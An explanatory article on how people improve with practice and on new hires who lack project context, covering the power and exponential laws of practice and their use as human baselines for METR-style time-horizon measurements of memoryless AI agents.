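# Human learning curves and ramp-up times as baselines for AI agents

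## Learning curves, human baselines and agents that start afresh

People get faster and make fewer mistakes as they repeat a task, an effect psychologists have studied since the 1880s. Newcomers to a workplace also improve, often over weeks or months, as they learn how things work there. Both kinds of learning matter for measuring AI, because researchers often describe what an AI system can do by how long the same work takes people, and that time depends heavily on what those people already know.

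METR, a research nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, had a data-analysis program that crashed because one step tried to save a plot to a location that did not exist. One of the program's maintainers fixed it in five minutes, while a skilled contractor who was new to the program took 81 minutes. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that both fixes earned the top mark, which meant that the team could adopt the code as it stood. Anyone comparing an AI agent with people on this task has to choose which of the two times to use, and the choice depends on what the agent knows when it starts.

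### What a learning curve plots

A learning curve plots performance against experience. Experience goes on the horizontal axis, measured in an experience unit such as trials, hours of work or items produced. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who published the first such results in 1885, memorised strings of nonsense syllables and counted trials. Theodore Wright, writing about aircraft factories in 1936, counted finished aeroplanes. Performance goes on the vertical axis, usually as the time a task takes, the error rate or a score. Times and error rates fall with learning while scores rise, so the same progress can appear as a downward or an upward line.

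The unit used to measure experience can change how fast a learner appears to improve. Suppose two technicians improve by the same amount with each repair, but one does five repairs a week and the other twenty. Their curves coincide when plotted against repairs, but when plotted against weeks, the busier technician appears to learn four times as fast. The same problem affects comparisons with AI agents, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes as typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent therefore fits more trials into a working day and will look better in a comparison by the hour than in one by the trial.

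A steep start on a learning curve plot means that performance changes a lot with little experience, although in everyday speech a "steep learning curve" means that something is hard to learn.

### Improvement within a task, between tasks and between models

People use the phrase for at least three kinds of improvement, which are easy to run together when the subject is AI.

Some improvement happens within a single long task. A programmer who spends a day debugging an unfamiliar system knows far more about it by the end. METR's typical example of a task that takes hours is this kind of debugging, in which each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. AI agents can also improve in this way while the task lasts.

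Psychologists and factory planners have usually used "learning curve" to mean improvement between tasks, where a person finishes one job, starts another of the same sort, and does it better. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up. Such a series is still well suited to studying practice, because one person who worked through all the problems would probably solve the last much faster than the first. An AI agent working through a queue of similar jobs is in the same position as that person, but whether its later jobs go any better is an open question.

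AI agents also improve from one generation of models to the next. When METR (2026) re-estimated the abilities of 14 models in January 2026, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out at 60 minutes on a scale of task length, OpenAI's GPT-5 at 214 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320. Plotted against release date, these numbers form a rising line that looks much like a person's learning curve. The line has kept rising, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the models were also getting harder to measure. But no agent on the line got better by doing its job, and the gains came from developers training new models. The "learning curve" of machine-learning research, a plot of a model's error against the amount of training, also concerns how developers make a model. A firm that finds its agents better this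 year than last may only be seeing the effect of a new release, which differs from the improvement an employee gains from a year's practice.

### General skill and context

The contractor who needed 81 minutes was an experienced professional. For this work, METR hires people in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity who have about five years of relevant experience on average. They can read unfamiliar code, interpret error messages and test fixes. These are general skills, which workers take with them from one employer to the next.

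The contractor lacked context, meaning knowledge specific to one project, workplace or client. Kwa and colleagues define it as information that experienced employees use on a task but that the task description leaves out and most outside experts do not have. In their example, again a bug, a maintainer can guess the cause from earlier bugs in the same package, knows where in the code to look, and knows the organisation's priorities well enough to choose between a quick patch and a thorough repair. This knowledge does not make the maintainer a better programmer in general, and most of the advantage would disappear at another company.

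A worker's speed can't always be divided neatly into a part due to skill and a part due to context. Some of METR's contractors got stuck on questions such as "what is DVC?" DVC is a publicly available program for managing data files and the steps that process them. Any outside expert could know it, but the maintainers knew it because their project used it every day. Cases at either extreme are still easy to classify, and the distinction is sharper for AI models than for people. The models that Kwa and colleagues tested consistently knew the tools and techniques but had trouble with the larger body of knowledge that work in a real codebase requires.

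### Why an agent starts afresh

An AI agent is a model together with a harness. The model takes in text and produces text. The harness, which METR calls a scaffold, is ordinary software that gives the model tools, carries out the actions the model proposes, and keeps the agent running. In the simplest harness that Kwa and colleagues used, the model writes a single command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget.

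At each step the harness sends the model a transcript of the task so far, with the instructions, the commands and their results. The model can take in only so much text at once, and this limit is its context window. When a long task produces more text than the window holds, the harness has to cut or condense something. (The word is unlucky. A context window is a quantity of text, and an agent may have a huge one and still have no context in the sense of knowing the project, much like a new hire with an excellent short-term memory.)

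This arrangement explains why, by default, nothing carries over between tasks. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and in ordinary use they do not change while the agent works. Whatever the agent learns about a codebase during a task exists only as text in the transcript, and it is lost when the harness starts a new transcript for the next task. An agent like this is memoryless: it may know a great deal from training, but it starts each task without anything it learned about the project in earlier ones.

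A harness can carry information from one task to the next. It can have the model write notes to a file, or store old transcripts, and then put the useful parts into the context window when a later task begins. Whether the agent learns from them depends on what the harness keeps, whether it supplies the right piece at the right moment, and how the model uses it, so the result reflects both the model and the harness.

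METR runs an agent on each task six times independently, and the agent starts each run with no memory of the others. A person could not repeat a task this way, because they would learn from the first attempt.

### From human minutes to a score for a model

A human baseline is a measurement of how people perform on a task, used as a point of comparison for an AI system. The 2025 study by Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 baselines totaling 2,529 hours of work. On most of the longer tasks, the people were contractors who worked in the same software environment as the agents, had their screens recorded, and earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. They had general skill but no context for the task, so they were fresh baseliners, whereas the maintainer who fixed the crash in five minutes is an insider.

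The researchers boil several people's times down to one number per task. They discard the failed attempts and take the geometric mean of the rest, so that times of 30, 60 and 120 minutes give 60 (the ordinary average would be 70). Then they run the agent on every task and note how often it succeeds. Success becomes rarer as the human time grows, and they fit a curve to the decline:

*p* = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

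Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is exactly one half. The horizon measures task difficulty, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in far less than two hours. It will also fail about half of such tasks.

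Kwa and colleagues put the 50% horizon of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, at about 39 minutes. They also found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If the ratio for o1 is five, the curve gives it an 80% chance on a task that takes people 8 minutes, 50% at 39 minutes and 20% at three and a quarter hours. For the same bug in METR's crashing program, the curve predicts that o1 will succeed about 85% of the time if *t* is the maintainer's five minutes, but about 35% of the time if *t* is the contractor's 81 minutes.

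o1 averaged 0.875 out of 1 over six attempts at that repair, which looks closer to the maintainer's number. But one bug is weak evidence. Across the handful of repairs that Kwa and colleagues tested, the agents did worse than the maintainers' times would predict and about as well as the contractors' times would. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, and warns that its estimates probably overstate how long an expert would need in the course of normal work.

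The human times are also rough because they include overhead. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, perhaps partly because of this overhead. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

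Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in METR's January 2026 suite, only 5 had measured human times, and the rest had estimates. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes the resulting uncertainty for Claude Opus 4.6. She cites a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and does not take the exact figure literally. The choice of people also matters at every task length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that an error as large as the usual difference between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. Counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time barely changed in any version of that analysis, so the trend across models is better supported than the horizon of any one model.

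For comparing abilities, the contractor is the fairer match for a memoryless agent, since both come to the work with general skill and no context. For a manager who already employs the maintainer, the relevant figure is the maintainer's five minutes. Neither time shows how people improve with practice. A fresh baseliner's time is close to the first point on a learning curve. The contractor would almost certainly have been faster on a second repair to the same program, whereas a memoryless agent would start again from the same point.

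## The power law of practice

A fresh baseliner's time gives one point on a learning curve, and psychologists have a formula for the points that follow. The power law of practice states that the time a task takes falls as a power of the number of times a person has done it:

*T*(*N*) = *A* + *B*(*N* + *E*)^(−*b*)

*T*(*N*) is the time the task takes on trial *N*. *A* is the asymptote, the time that performance approaches with practice but never goes below. *B* is the range of improvement, the most that practice can take off the first trial's time of *A* + *B* when *E* is zero. The exponent *b* sets how quickly the time falls toward *A*. *E* is prior practice, which Lane (1986), in *Skill Acquisition Curves and Military Training*, expresses as the number of trials that would have brought a beginner to the level at which measurement starts.

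Researchers often set *A* and *E* to zero because estimating them makes the fitting harder. That leaves *T* = *BN*^(−*b*), and taking logarithms gives log *T* = log *B* − *b* log *N*. On a plot with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope −*b*, so some authors call the power law the log-log linear learning law.

Suppose a clerk takes 60 minutes to prepare a certain kind of report for the first time, with *A* = 0, *E* = 0 and *b* = 0.322. Since 2^(−0.322) is about 0.8, every doubling of the number of reports cuts the time per report by about 20%.

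| Report number | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 60 | 48 | 38.4 | 30.7 | 24.6 |

The clerk saves 12 minutes between the first report and the second, but only 6 between the eighth and the sixteenth. Getting from 60 minutes to 24.6 takes 15 reports after the first, and cutting the time by the same proportion again, to about 10 minutes, takes another 240.

If ten of the 60 minutes are spent waiting for a database, the asymptote *A* is 10, *B* is 50, and the five times become 60, 50, 42, 35.6 and 30.5 minutes. The line on the logarithmic plot now bends and levels off towards ten minutes.

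Exponents vary between tasks. *Learning and Retention* (Ritter, Baxter and colleagues, 2010) gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.5, so doubling the amount of practice cuts the time a task takes by 7% to 29%.

### Prior practice and flat curves

Suppose the clerk has a colleague who had already prepared 50 of these reports before timing began, so *E* is 50 and everything else stays the same. The colleague's first timed report takes 60 × 51^(−0.322), or 16.9 minutes, and the second takes 16.8, an improvement of 0.6%, or about six seconds. Over 16 timed reports, the colleague improves by 8% and the clerk by 59%.

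Both people follow the same formula with the same exponent, but the colleague's curve looks flat on a chart because the colleague starts with more experience. The colleague has 51 reports' worth of experience at the first measurement and must reach 102 to get the next 20% improvement, which the clerk gets from a single report. An observer who sees only the flat curve might wrongly conclude that the colleague has stopped learning, or that the task leaves nothing to learn.

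A short series of times doesn't directly show *E*, because a flat curve might mean a lot of prior practice, a small exponent, or a time already close to the asymptote. Roessingh and Hilburn (2000), in *The Power Law of Practice in adaptive training applications*, note that when researchers fit all four parameters, the estimates depend so strongly on one another that quite different sets of values can match the same data. Ritter and colleagues observe that most researchers ignore prior practice, on the grounds that the laboratory task is new to the learner. For a familiar task, the formula fits less well without it.

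Giving a person one value of *E* for a whole task is also a simplification. METR's contractors have a lot of prior practice at general programming but almost none with the program they are working on. Suppose a contractor's first repair takes an hour, half of it spent on general steps with *E* = 50 and half on learning their way around the program with *E* = 0. If both halves follow the law with the clerk's exponent, a second, similar repair takes about 54 minutes, and nearly all of the six minutes saved come from the unfamiliar half. A skilled person's early gains on an unfamiliar project would then come mostly from learning its context.

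### From mirror tracing to a general law

The first evidence came from G. S. Snoddy, who in 1926 had people trace a figure while seeing it only in a mirror, which makes the hand seem to go the wrong way. They improved quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Lane reports that the psychologist Paul Fitts credited Snoddy as the first to identify the power-law form. In *Snoddy (1926) revisited*, Stratton, Liu and colleagues (2007) had 16 adults learn a tracing task over five days with either a normal or a reversed image. A power function again fitted the group's average best, but an exponential curve fitted individuals better.

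In 1959, E. R. F. W. Crossman studied how long factory operators took to make a cigar on a cigar-making machine, and found that the time fell as a power of the number of cigars made. The study appears in nearly every textbook on the subject. Based on these data and results from other tasks, Crossman endorsed the power law as a general rule.

The operators eventually stopped improving because, according to Ritter and colleagues, they had become faster than the machine could pass them material. The equipment therefore set the asymptote in this case, and the operators might well have kept improving on a faster machine.

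Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom of Carnegie Mellon University proposed a law of psychology based on these scattered results. Their 1981 chapter, "Mechanisms of Skill Acquisition and the Law of Practice", opens John R. Anderson's *Cognitive Skills and Their Acquisition*, a collection of papers from a 1980 symposium. All their practice data came from work that other researchers had published over about fifty years, on tasks including mirror tracing, cigar making, reading upside-down text, scanning a display for targets, recognising combinations of words and playing solitaire.

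One of their best cases was an experiment Robert Seibel published in 1963. A person sat in front of ten lights and ten buttons and, when some of the lights came on, pressed the matching buttons as fast as possible. There were 1,023 possible patterns, excluding the one with no lights. Seibel's data cover more than 75,000 trials, and response times were still falling late in the series.

Newell and Rosenbloom found that a power function fitted the data from all these tasks, usually accounting for 90 to 100% of the variation in the times. They described the fit as good but approximate, because the small remaining errors were not entirely random. They also argued that such a widespread pattern probably has a single cause.

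Those percentages are less impressive than they look. Roessingh and Hilburn concluded that Newell and Rosenbloom had probably fitted straight lines to the logarithms of the times, which shrinks the errors on trials that are slower than predicted. If the formula predicts 50 seconds, it is off by 0.18 on the logarithmic scale for a 75-second trial and by 0.30 for a 25-second trial, although both errors are 25 seconds. People's times include more unusually slow trials than unusually fast ones, so logarithms understate some of the biggest errors. A line can therefore fit the logarithms very well and still predict actual times badly.

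Roessingh and Hilburn also tested the formula. Thirty-six students each played Space Fortress, a computer game designed for training research, for 2.5 to 16 hours. The researchers fitted all four parameters to each student's times and calculated how many fortresses the student should have destroyed in the hours played. The predictions were too high for every student, by 17% on average, even though the formula had been fitted to those same times. The researchers could not rule out that the error came from their fitting method, which often had trouble converging.

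Their remaining objection is weaker. In the simple formula, an exponent above 0.5 implies that the output per hour of someone who practises without a break rises faster and faster, which conflicts with the usual idea of diminishing returns. Newell and Rosenbloom reported an exponent of 0.81 for one visual-search task. But the acceleration comes from the assumption that times can shrink towards zero. Adding even a small asymptote makes the gains per hour slow down again, as Roessingh and Hilburn's own curves show.

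Lane fitted four kinds of curve to 15 sets of learning data, and 39 of the 60 fits explained at least 90% of the variation. The power law was among the best and the exponential was the worst, but most of the fits would have looked convincing on their own, so a good fit is weak evidence for any particular curve. It is well supported that gains on a repeated task come quickly at first and then ever more slowly, but much less certain that the curve is exactly a power function.

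### Chunks, stored answers and compiled rules

Several theories explain why practice should produce such a curve. They disagree most clearly about how a practised person performs on a new item.

Rosenbloom and Newell's *Learning by Chunking* explains the power law by chunking. A chunk is a pattern that a person stores as a unit, built from smaller chunks they already have. On Seibel's task, a beginner finds each lit light and presses its button, one light at a time. When two patterns come one after the other, the learner may join them and their button presses into one larger chunk, and then handle both in a single step the next time they appear. In Rosenbloom and Newell's computer model, a trial takes 13 processing cycles plus 31 for every pattern, so a trial with four lit lights takes 137 cycles if the model treats them separately, 75 if it treats them as two pairs, and 44 if all four form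 one chunk.

The gains slow down because large patterns rarely recur. Any particular setting of two lights comes up on about a quarter of trials, but a particular setting of all ten comes up once in 1,023 trials on average. The learner picks up small chunks early and uses them often, but has few chances to learn or use large ones.

A simulation of 72,633 trials gave a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes, as the theory requires. To get this result, Rosenbloom and Newell had to slow the learning by giving the program only a 1% chance of storing a chunk at each opportunity. Otherwise it would have learned every pattern within about four passes through the full set. They also ran these trials on a shortcut program that estimated what the full model would do, because the full model had completed only nine trials with five lights. The simulation shows that chunking can produce the right sort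 of curve, but it is not evidence that people learn this way.

If they do, practice should help with new items in proportion to the familiar parts they contain. Players would respond to a pattern of ten lights that they had never seen faster than they responded to patterns on the first day, because its pairs and triples would be familiar.

Gordon Logan's instance theory (*Shapes of Reaction-Time Distributions and Shapes of Learning Curves*, 1992) assumes that a beginner works out each answer by a general method, such as counting on from a letter to check that A + 3 = D. Each time, the person stores the answer as a separate memory. When the same problem returns, all the stored memories of it race one another and the general method, and the first to finish supplies the answer.

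Each added memory makes a fast retrieval more likely, but it helps less than the one before because the fastest existing retrieval is already quick. Logan derives the power law from this by assuming that retrieval times are independent and all follow the same Weibull distribution, which starts at zero and usually has a long tail of slow times. The fastest of *n* such times follows the same distribution with every time multiplied by *n*^(−1/*c*), where *c* describes the distribution's shape. With *c* = 2, four memories halve the average time and sixteen cut it to a quarter. The clerk's 20% saving per doubling would correspond to a *c* of about 3.1.

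This theory is stricter than one that only allows a power law, because it also requires the spread of a person's times to shrink at the same rate as their average. Logan tested the predictions on 12 data sets from two experiments and mostly confirmed them. He concedes that the mathematics is not strictly valid while the general method is still in the race, but argues from simulations that the error is small.

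Instance theory predicts that practice on some items gives no benefit on new ones. Someone who has checked A + 3 = D a hundred times has no stored answer for G + 5 = L and has to count, at roughly a beginner's speed.

John Anderson argues that practice compiles knowledge into procedures. The learner starts with facts or instructions and has to recall and interpret them one by one, which is slow and leads to mistakes. A new user of a word processor might think through "select the word, cut it, move the cursor, paste it." With use, the steps merge into a rule that runs directly, such as "if the goal is to move a word, make these keystrokes." In *Problem Solving and Learning*, Anderson (1993) calls such an if-then pairing a production rule. He explains continued improvement by the rule growing stronger with practice, so that it comes to mind faster, with smaller and smaller gains.

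A compiled rule should work as well on new items as on old ones, provided it applies, but it should help much less when the task is reversed. *Practice and Retention* (Anderson, Fincham and Douglass, 1999) describes experiments that bear on both predictions. Participants memorised two times for each of several sports, such as skydiving at 5 p.m. on a Saturday and again at 4 p.m. on the Monday. They then learned that each sport had its own rule (for skydiving, two days later and one hour earlier) and practised applying the rules to other days and hours. They got faster with new examples, which memory of earlier answers cannot easily explain, although some examples could recur on later days. In an earlier experiment with the same task, participants who had practised working out the second time from the first were faster in that direction than in reverse. When they only had to recall the memorised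 facts, direction made no difference.

Professional work rarely repeats exactly, so a useful test case is a contractor fixing a second, different bug in the same program. Instance theory alone predicts time savings only on steps that repeat, such as the command that runs the tests. Chunking theory predicts that the contractor also recognizes familiar stretches of code at a glance. Compilation theory predicts further savings from any debugging procedures that carry over, including to other programs. These mechanisms can all operate in one person, and a smooth curve of total times can't show how much each contributes.

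### What the law covers

The power law describes how fast a person correctly performs one repeated task. Roessingh and Hilburn add that it applies only when the person controls the pace. For example, a pilot flying a standard circuit around an airfield has to follow air traffic control's instructions on speed and position, so an expert takes about as long as a trainee, and circuit time is almost useless as a measure of skill.

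The formula predicts time but not quality. Ritter and colleagues report that practised people also make fewer noticeable errors, usually because they catch them in time, and that their times vary less. The law applies only to successful trials at a fixed standard of accuracy, so two people could have identical curves while one of them does much better work above that standard. METR's human times fit this restriction because the researchers discard failed attempts before averaging. An AI agent's score on the same tasks is a success rate, and the formula does not predict how that should change with practice.

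Researchers sometimes use the same formula for measures other than time. *Dissociable effects of practice variability on learning motor and timing skills* applies it to how unevenly non-musicians kept time over 144 practice trials. All of these are measures of performance, which Logan points out depends on motivation, stress and distraction as well as learning, so a worker who speeds up just before a deadline may not have learned anything.

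*N* counts repetitions of a single task, so the formula does not describe how practice at one task affects another. It also does not give the exponent for a task that nobody has measured. Lane looked for a way to predict training times from a task's characteristics and did not find one. The general shape recurred, but the parameters varied from task to task without a usable pattern, so the only way to know how quickly people improve at a given job is to time them doing it.

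The formula also has no term for the time between trials, so it predicts the same completion time for trial 33 whether that trial comes a minute or a month after trial 32. In one of the sports experiments that Anderson and colleagues analyse, participants practised 32 rounds a day for four days and were noticeably slower at the start of each new day than at the end of the day before. They regained most of the lost speed after a few trials.

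Anderson and colleagues account for this by having each practice contribute less as it ages. The strength of a memory is the sum of *t*^(−*d*) over all earlier practices, where *t* is the time since each one, and response time is a fixed minimum plus an amount inversely proportional to strength. They estimated *d* at 0.61, so a practice one round old adds 1 to the strength, one ten rounds old adds about 0.25, and one a hundred rounds old adds 0.06. By the end of a session, a learner has several very recent practices to draw on. The next morning the learner has none until the first few trials supply them.

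If practices come at regular intervals, this sum grows roughly as *n*^(1−*d*), and the ordinary power law reappears with an exponent of about 0.39, close to the 0.41 that Anderson and colleagues got by fitting a power curve directly. The version that includes the age of each practice explained 98.6% of the variation, and the power curve explained 96.6%. The small difference matters because it includes the slow trials at the start of each day. A night's break added about 10 rounds of ageing, compared with 32 for a session of practice, so forgetting slowed down after the session ended. But it did not stop, and someone who does a task only a few times a year will be slow at the start nearly every time.

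## Why individual learners often depart from the power law

Most of the evidence for the power law of practice comes from averages over several people. Newell and Rosenbloom found that the power function fitted all 15 of their data sets better than its main rival, the exponential. But they had averaged each set across participants first, as Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018) point out in *Refining the Law of Practice*. One person's curve often looks different, which matters for predicting how fast a particular worker will improve.

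### A constant share of what remains

The exponential law of practice states that each trial removes a constant share of the improvement still to come:

*T*(*N*) = *A* + *B*e^(−*rN*)

As before, *T*(*N*) is the time on trial *N* and *A* is the asymptote. *B* is the gap between the starting time and the asymptote, and *r* is the rate at which practice closes that gap.

The clerk with the ten-minute database wait followed the power law, closing 20% of the gap with each doubling of experience. The clerk's time fell from 60 minutes to 30.5 by the 16th report. A clerk who follows the exponential law and closes 20% of the gap with each report reaches 30.5 minutes on the fifth.

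The relative learning rate measures this difference. It is the current speed of improvement divided by the improvement still possible, or roughly the share of the remaining gap that the next trial will close. It always equals *r* for an exponential, but for a power function it is *b*/(*N* + *E*), which shrinks with practice. For the power-law clerk, with an exponent of 0.322 and no prior practice, it falls from 0.32 at the first report to 0.02 at the sixteenth.

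Prior practice also has different effects under the two laws. Under the power law, the clerk's colleague, with 50 earlier reports, has a relative learning rate of only 0.006 when timing begins. Under the exponential law, earlier practice reduces *B* without changing *r*, so the colleague has less left to gain but closes the remaining gap at the same relative rate as a beginner.

Evans and colleagues connect the rates to theories of learning. A constant rate suggests one learning process running at one speed. A falling rate suggests several processes, where the quick ones finish early and only the slow ones produce later gains.

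### What averaging does to a curve

Suppose two people both follow the exponential law, one at a rate of 0.5 per trial and the other at 0.05. Both start 60 minutes above their best possible time.

| Trials completed | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner, minutes above best | 60 | 22.1 | 4.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Slow learner, minutes above best | 60 | 54.3 | 46.7 | 36.4 | 22.1 |
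| Average of the two | 60 | 38.2 | 25.8 | 18.4 | 11.0 |
| Relative learning rate of the average | 0.275 | 0.180 | 0.093 | 0.055 | 0.050 |

The fast learner closes 39% of the remaining gap on every trial and the slow learner about 5%, so neither slows down in relative terms. Yet the relative learning rate of their average falls from 0.275 to about 0.055 after ten trials. Both learners contribute to the improvement at first, but by the tenth trial the fast one has almost nothing left to gain and nearly all further progress comes from the slow one. Someone who saw only the average would think that practice was losing its effect.

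With two learners, the average is not quite a power function, because its relative rate levels off at 0.05 instead of falling towards zero, but with many learners it can be exactly one. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* proves this for a large group whose rates follow a gamma distribution, which can describe, for instance, many slow learners and a few very fast ones. If *k* and *s* are the distribution's shape and scale, the average of the learners' exponential curves after practice time *t* is (1 + *st*)^(−*k*). The average stays exactly exponential only if everyone learns at the same rate.

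Averaging even a small group of learners can make exponential learning look like a power law. In simulated experiments with 20 practice episodes, the power function fitted the average curve better than the exponential once there were more than a few learners, even though every individual curve was generated as an exponential.

Averaging over the parts of a task has the same effect as averaging over people. If a student learns some foreign words quickly and others slowly, the student's average over all the words can follow a power function even though each word follows an exponential. Most jobs contain easy and hard steps, so one worker's total time may combine different learning curves in the same way.

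Average learning curves can also mislead when some people stop practising. In *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education*, the share of correct answers when pupils practised a pitch rose from 65.6% on the first attempt to 72.7% on the thirtieth. But only 11.8% of the practice sequences lasted thirty attempts, so some of the late rise may reflect which learners kept going rather than improvement. A company that averages the times of everyone still in the job each month has the same problem if slower recruits tend to leave.

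### Curves fitted to one person at a time

In 2000, Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort published a survey that proposed abandoning the power law. They fitted power and exponential functions to 40 data sets, which held 7,910 learning series from 475 people in 24 experiments. The tasks included memory search, mental arithmetic and motor learning. The exponential fitted better in every unaveraged data set, while averaging biased the comparison towards the power function. *Playing off the curve* (Gaschler, Progscha and colleagues, 2014) reports that the exponential fitted better in 33 of the 40 sets, with an average improvement in fit of 17%.

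Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort objected that Newell and Rosenbloom had fitted their curves to averages, because averaging alone can make exponential learners look as if they follow a power law. If Newell and Rosenbloom also fitted straight lines to logarithms, as Roessingh and Hilburn believe, that would have further disadvantaged the exponential. To draw an exponential as a straight line, a researcher has to subtract the asymptote from each time and take the logarithm of the result. Negative numbers have no logarithm, so the estimated asymptote has to be below the fastest single trial. Suppose a practised person averages ten seconds but once manages eight. The estimated asymptote is then below eight, so the person still seems able to improve by more than two seconds on every later ten-second trial. The line flattens, which counts against the exponential even though the person has simply stopped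 improving.

One weakness of the survey is that a function can fit better merely because it is flexible enough to follow random variation. Evans and colleagues therefore refitted 17 of the data sets, using a criterion that estimates how well each curve would predict a trial left out of the fit. An exponential curve, with or without the delay described below, scored best in 15 of the 17, and the plain power function in none. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort worked on both studies, so the second is a more careful test but not an independent one.

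Evans and colleagues also found that power functions gave implausible times for the beginning and end of practice. For one person learning a sequence of key presses, the power function gave a typical time of 15.9 seconds on the first trial and 0.11 seconds after unlimited practice. The exponential function gave 6.3 and 1.71 seconds. Estimates of how fast a worker will eventually become depend on the fitted time after unlimited practice.

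### Slow starts and changes of method

Both laws assume that the biggest gains come first. Evans and colleagues added a delay, τ, to allow for people who make little progress at the beginning:

*T*(*N*) = *A* + *B*(τ + 1)/(τ + e^(*rN*))

When τ is zero, this is the ordinary exponential. With τ = 20, *r* = 0.3 and a starting gap of 60 minutes, the gap shrinks by 8.5 minutes over the first five trials, 20 over each of the next two sets of five, and 8.5 over the last five. The relative learning rate rises from 0.014 to almost 0.3.

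This delayed exponential fit 11 of the 17 data sets best, and a power function with a delay fit best in two more, both from mental arithmetic. A likely reason for the delay is a change of method, such as the switch from counting to remembering in Logan's letter sums.

Some learners speed up abruptly. Evans and colleagues also analysed data that the psychologist T. C. Rickard published in 2004, where 71% of the practice series had sharp drops in time. The delayed exponential again fitted better than the other curves, but it described about half of the series poorly because people who had found a quicker method sometimes went back to the slower one.

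Longer records show several such changes. In *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, Donner and Hardy (2015) analyzed 25,280 curves from Lumosity, a website that offers short exercises in skills such as memory and attention. Each curve held one person's first 500 scores on one exercise. The researchers fitted the curves with power functions joined end to end, and most often needed two or three per curve. After subtracting the random variation in the scores, the joined functions explained 90.7% of the variance, compared with 86% for single power functions.

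Adding pieces to a curve always improves its fit, so Donner and Hardy applied a strict test before accepting each join, and checked the test on artificial data. It found a false join in 18% of the artificial curves that had none, and missed every join in 22% of those that had some. The number of joins in any one person's curve is therefore uncertain, but the advantage of the piecewise fit across all four exercises is hard to attribute to chance.

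Scores fell immediately after 78% of the joins between pieces, but within 50 exercises more than 80% of the new pieces had passed the level the old piece would have reached. None of this showed in the averages over all learners, where a single power function explained more than 99% of the variation.

Donner and Hardy interpret the joins as changes of strategy, though they did not observe what people were doing. Mental arithmetic experiments from the 1990s did record which method people used. Participants saw the same problems, such as 45 × 27, repeatedly, and had 850 milliseconds to choose between remembering the answer and calculating it. For participants who often used both methods, a separate power curve for each method predicted solution times better than one curve for the whole task in all 46 comparisons. They also switched back and forth between methods two or three times per problem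 on average. Practice seems to improve a method, and part of what looks like slow general progress is people using the better method more often.

These results are mainly evidence against using any single smooth curve, and they do less to settle which of the two laws is better. Joined exponentials explained 90.4% of the variance in Donner and Hardy's data, almost as much as joined power functions. Programmers who switch from reading files one by one to searching a codebase with a tool may likewise work more slowly for a week and then become much faster, and no curve fitted to their earlier work could have predicted this.

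### Starting level and learning rate

People's learning curves can differ because they start at different levels or learn at different rates. Ken Koedinger of Carnegie Mellon University and three colleagues tried to separate these two causes in a 2023 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They analysed 1.3 million practice attempts by nearly 7,000 students using educational software, in 27 data sets covering mathematics, science, language and computing.

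Their curves show accuracy, not time, because they measured whether a student answered correctly on the first try. For each student and skill, the model fits a straight line on the scale of log odds, the logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The line's starting height is the student's initial knowledge, and its slope is the learning rate.

*Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) restates the main figures from Koedinger and colleagues. A typical student began at about 65% correct and needed about seven attempts to reach 80%. Students at the 25th percentile for initial knowledge needed about 13 attempts, and those at the 75th needed about four. Students at the 25th percentile for learning rate needed eight attempts, and those at the 75th needed seven. Koedinger and colleagues concluded that students differ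 greatly in where they start but learn at remarkably similar rates.

Other researchers have since found the same pattern. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali of the education company Carnegie Learning report it for more than 15,000 students in *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*. In *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, a study of general chemistry, the middle half of students began between 54% and 69% correct, but their lines then rose almost in parallel. *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (2026) reports stable learning rates across students, although they typically learned facts and categories faster than rules and procedures.

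All of this practice took place in favourable conditions. Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner* notes that the software in the 2023 study kept students active and gave them immediate feedback. New employees often wait days for feedback, and some get much more help than others, so their learning rates may vary more than the students' did.

Lee and colleagues raise a more serious objection. The model fitted one straight line to each student's attempts at a skill, whether the student had practised it a handful of times or several hundred. Learning curves flatten with practice, so a line through a hundred attempts is shallower than a line through the first ten. Many tutoring programs also stop offering practice once a student has mastered a skill, so slow learners end up with longer records than quick ones. In one college data set, the 16% of practice sequences that ran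 past ten attempts supplied 80% of the observations.

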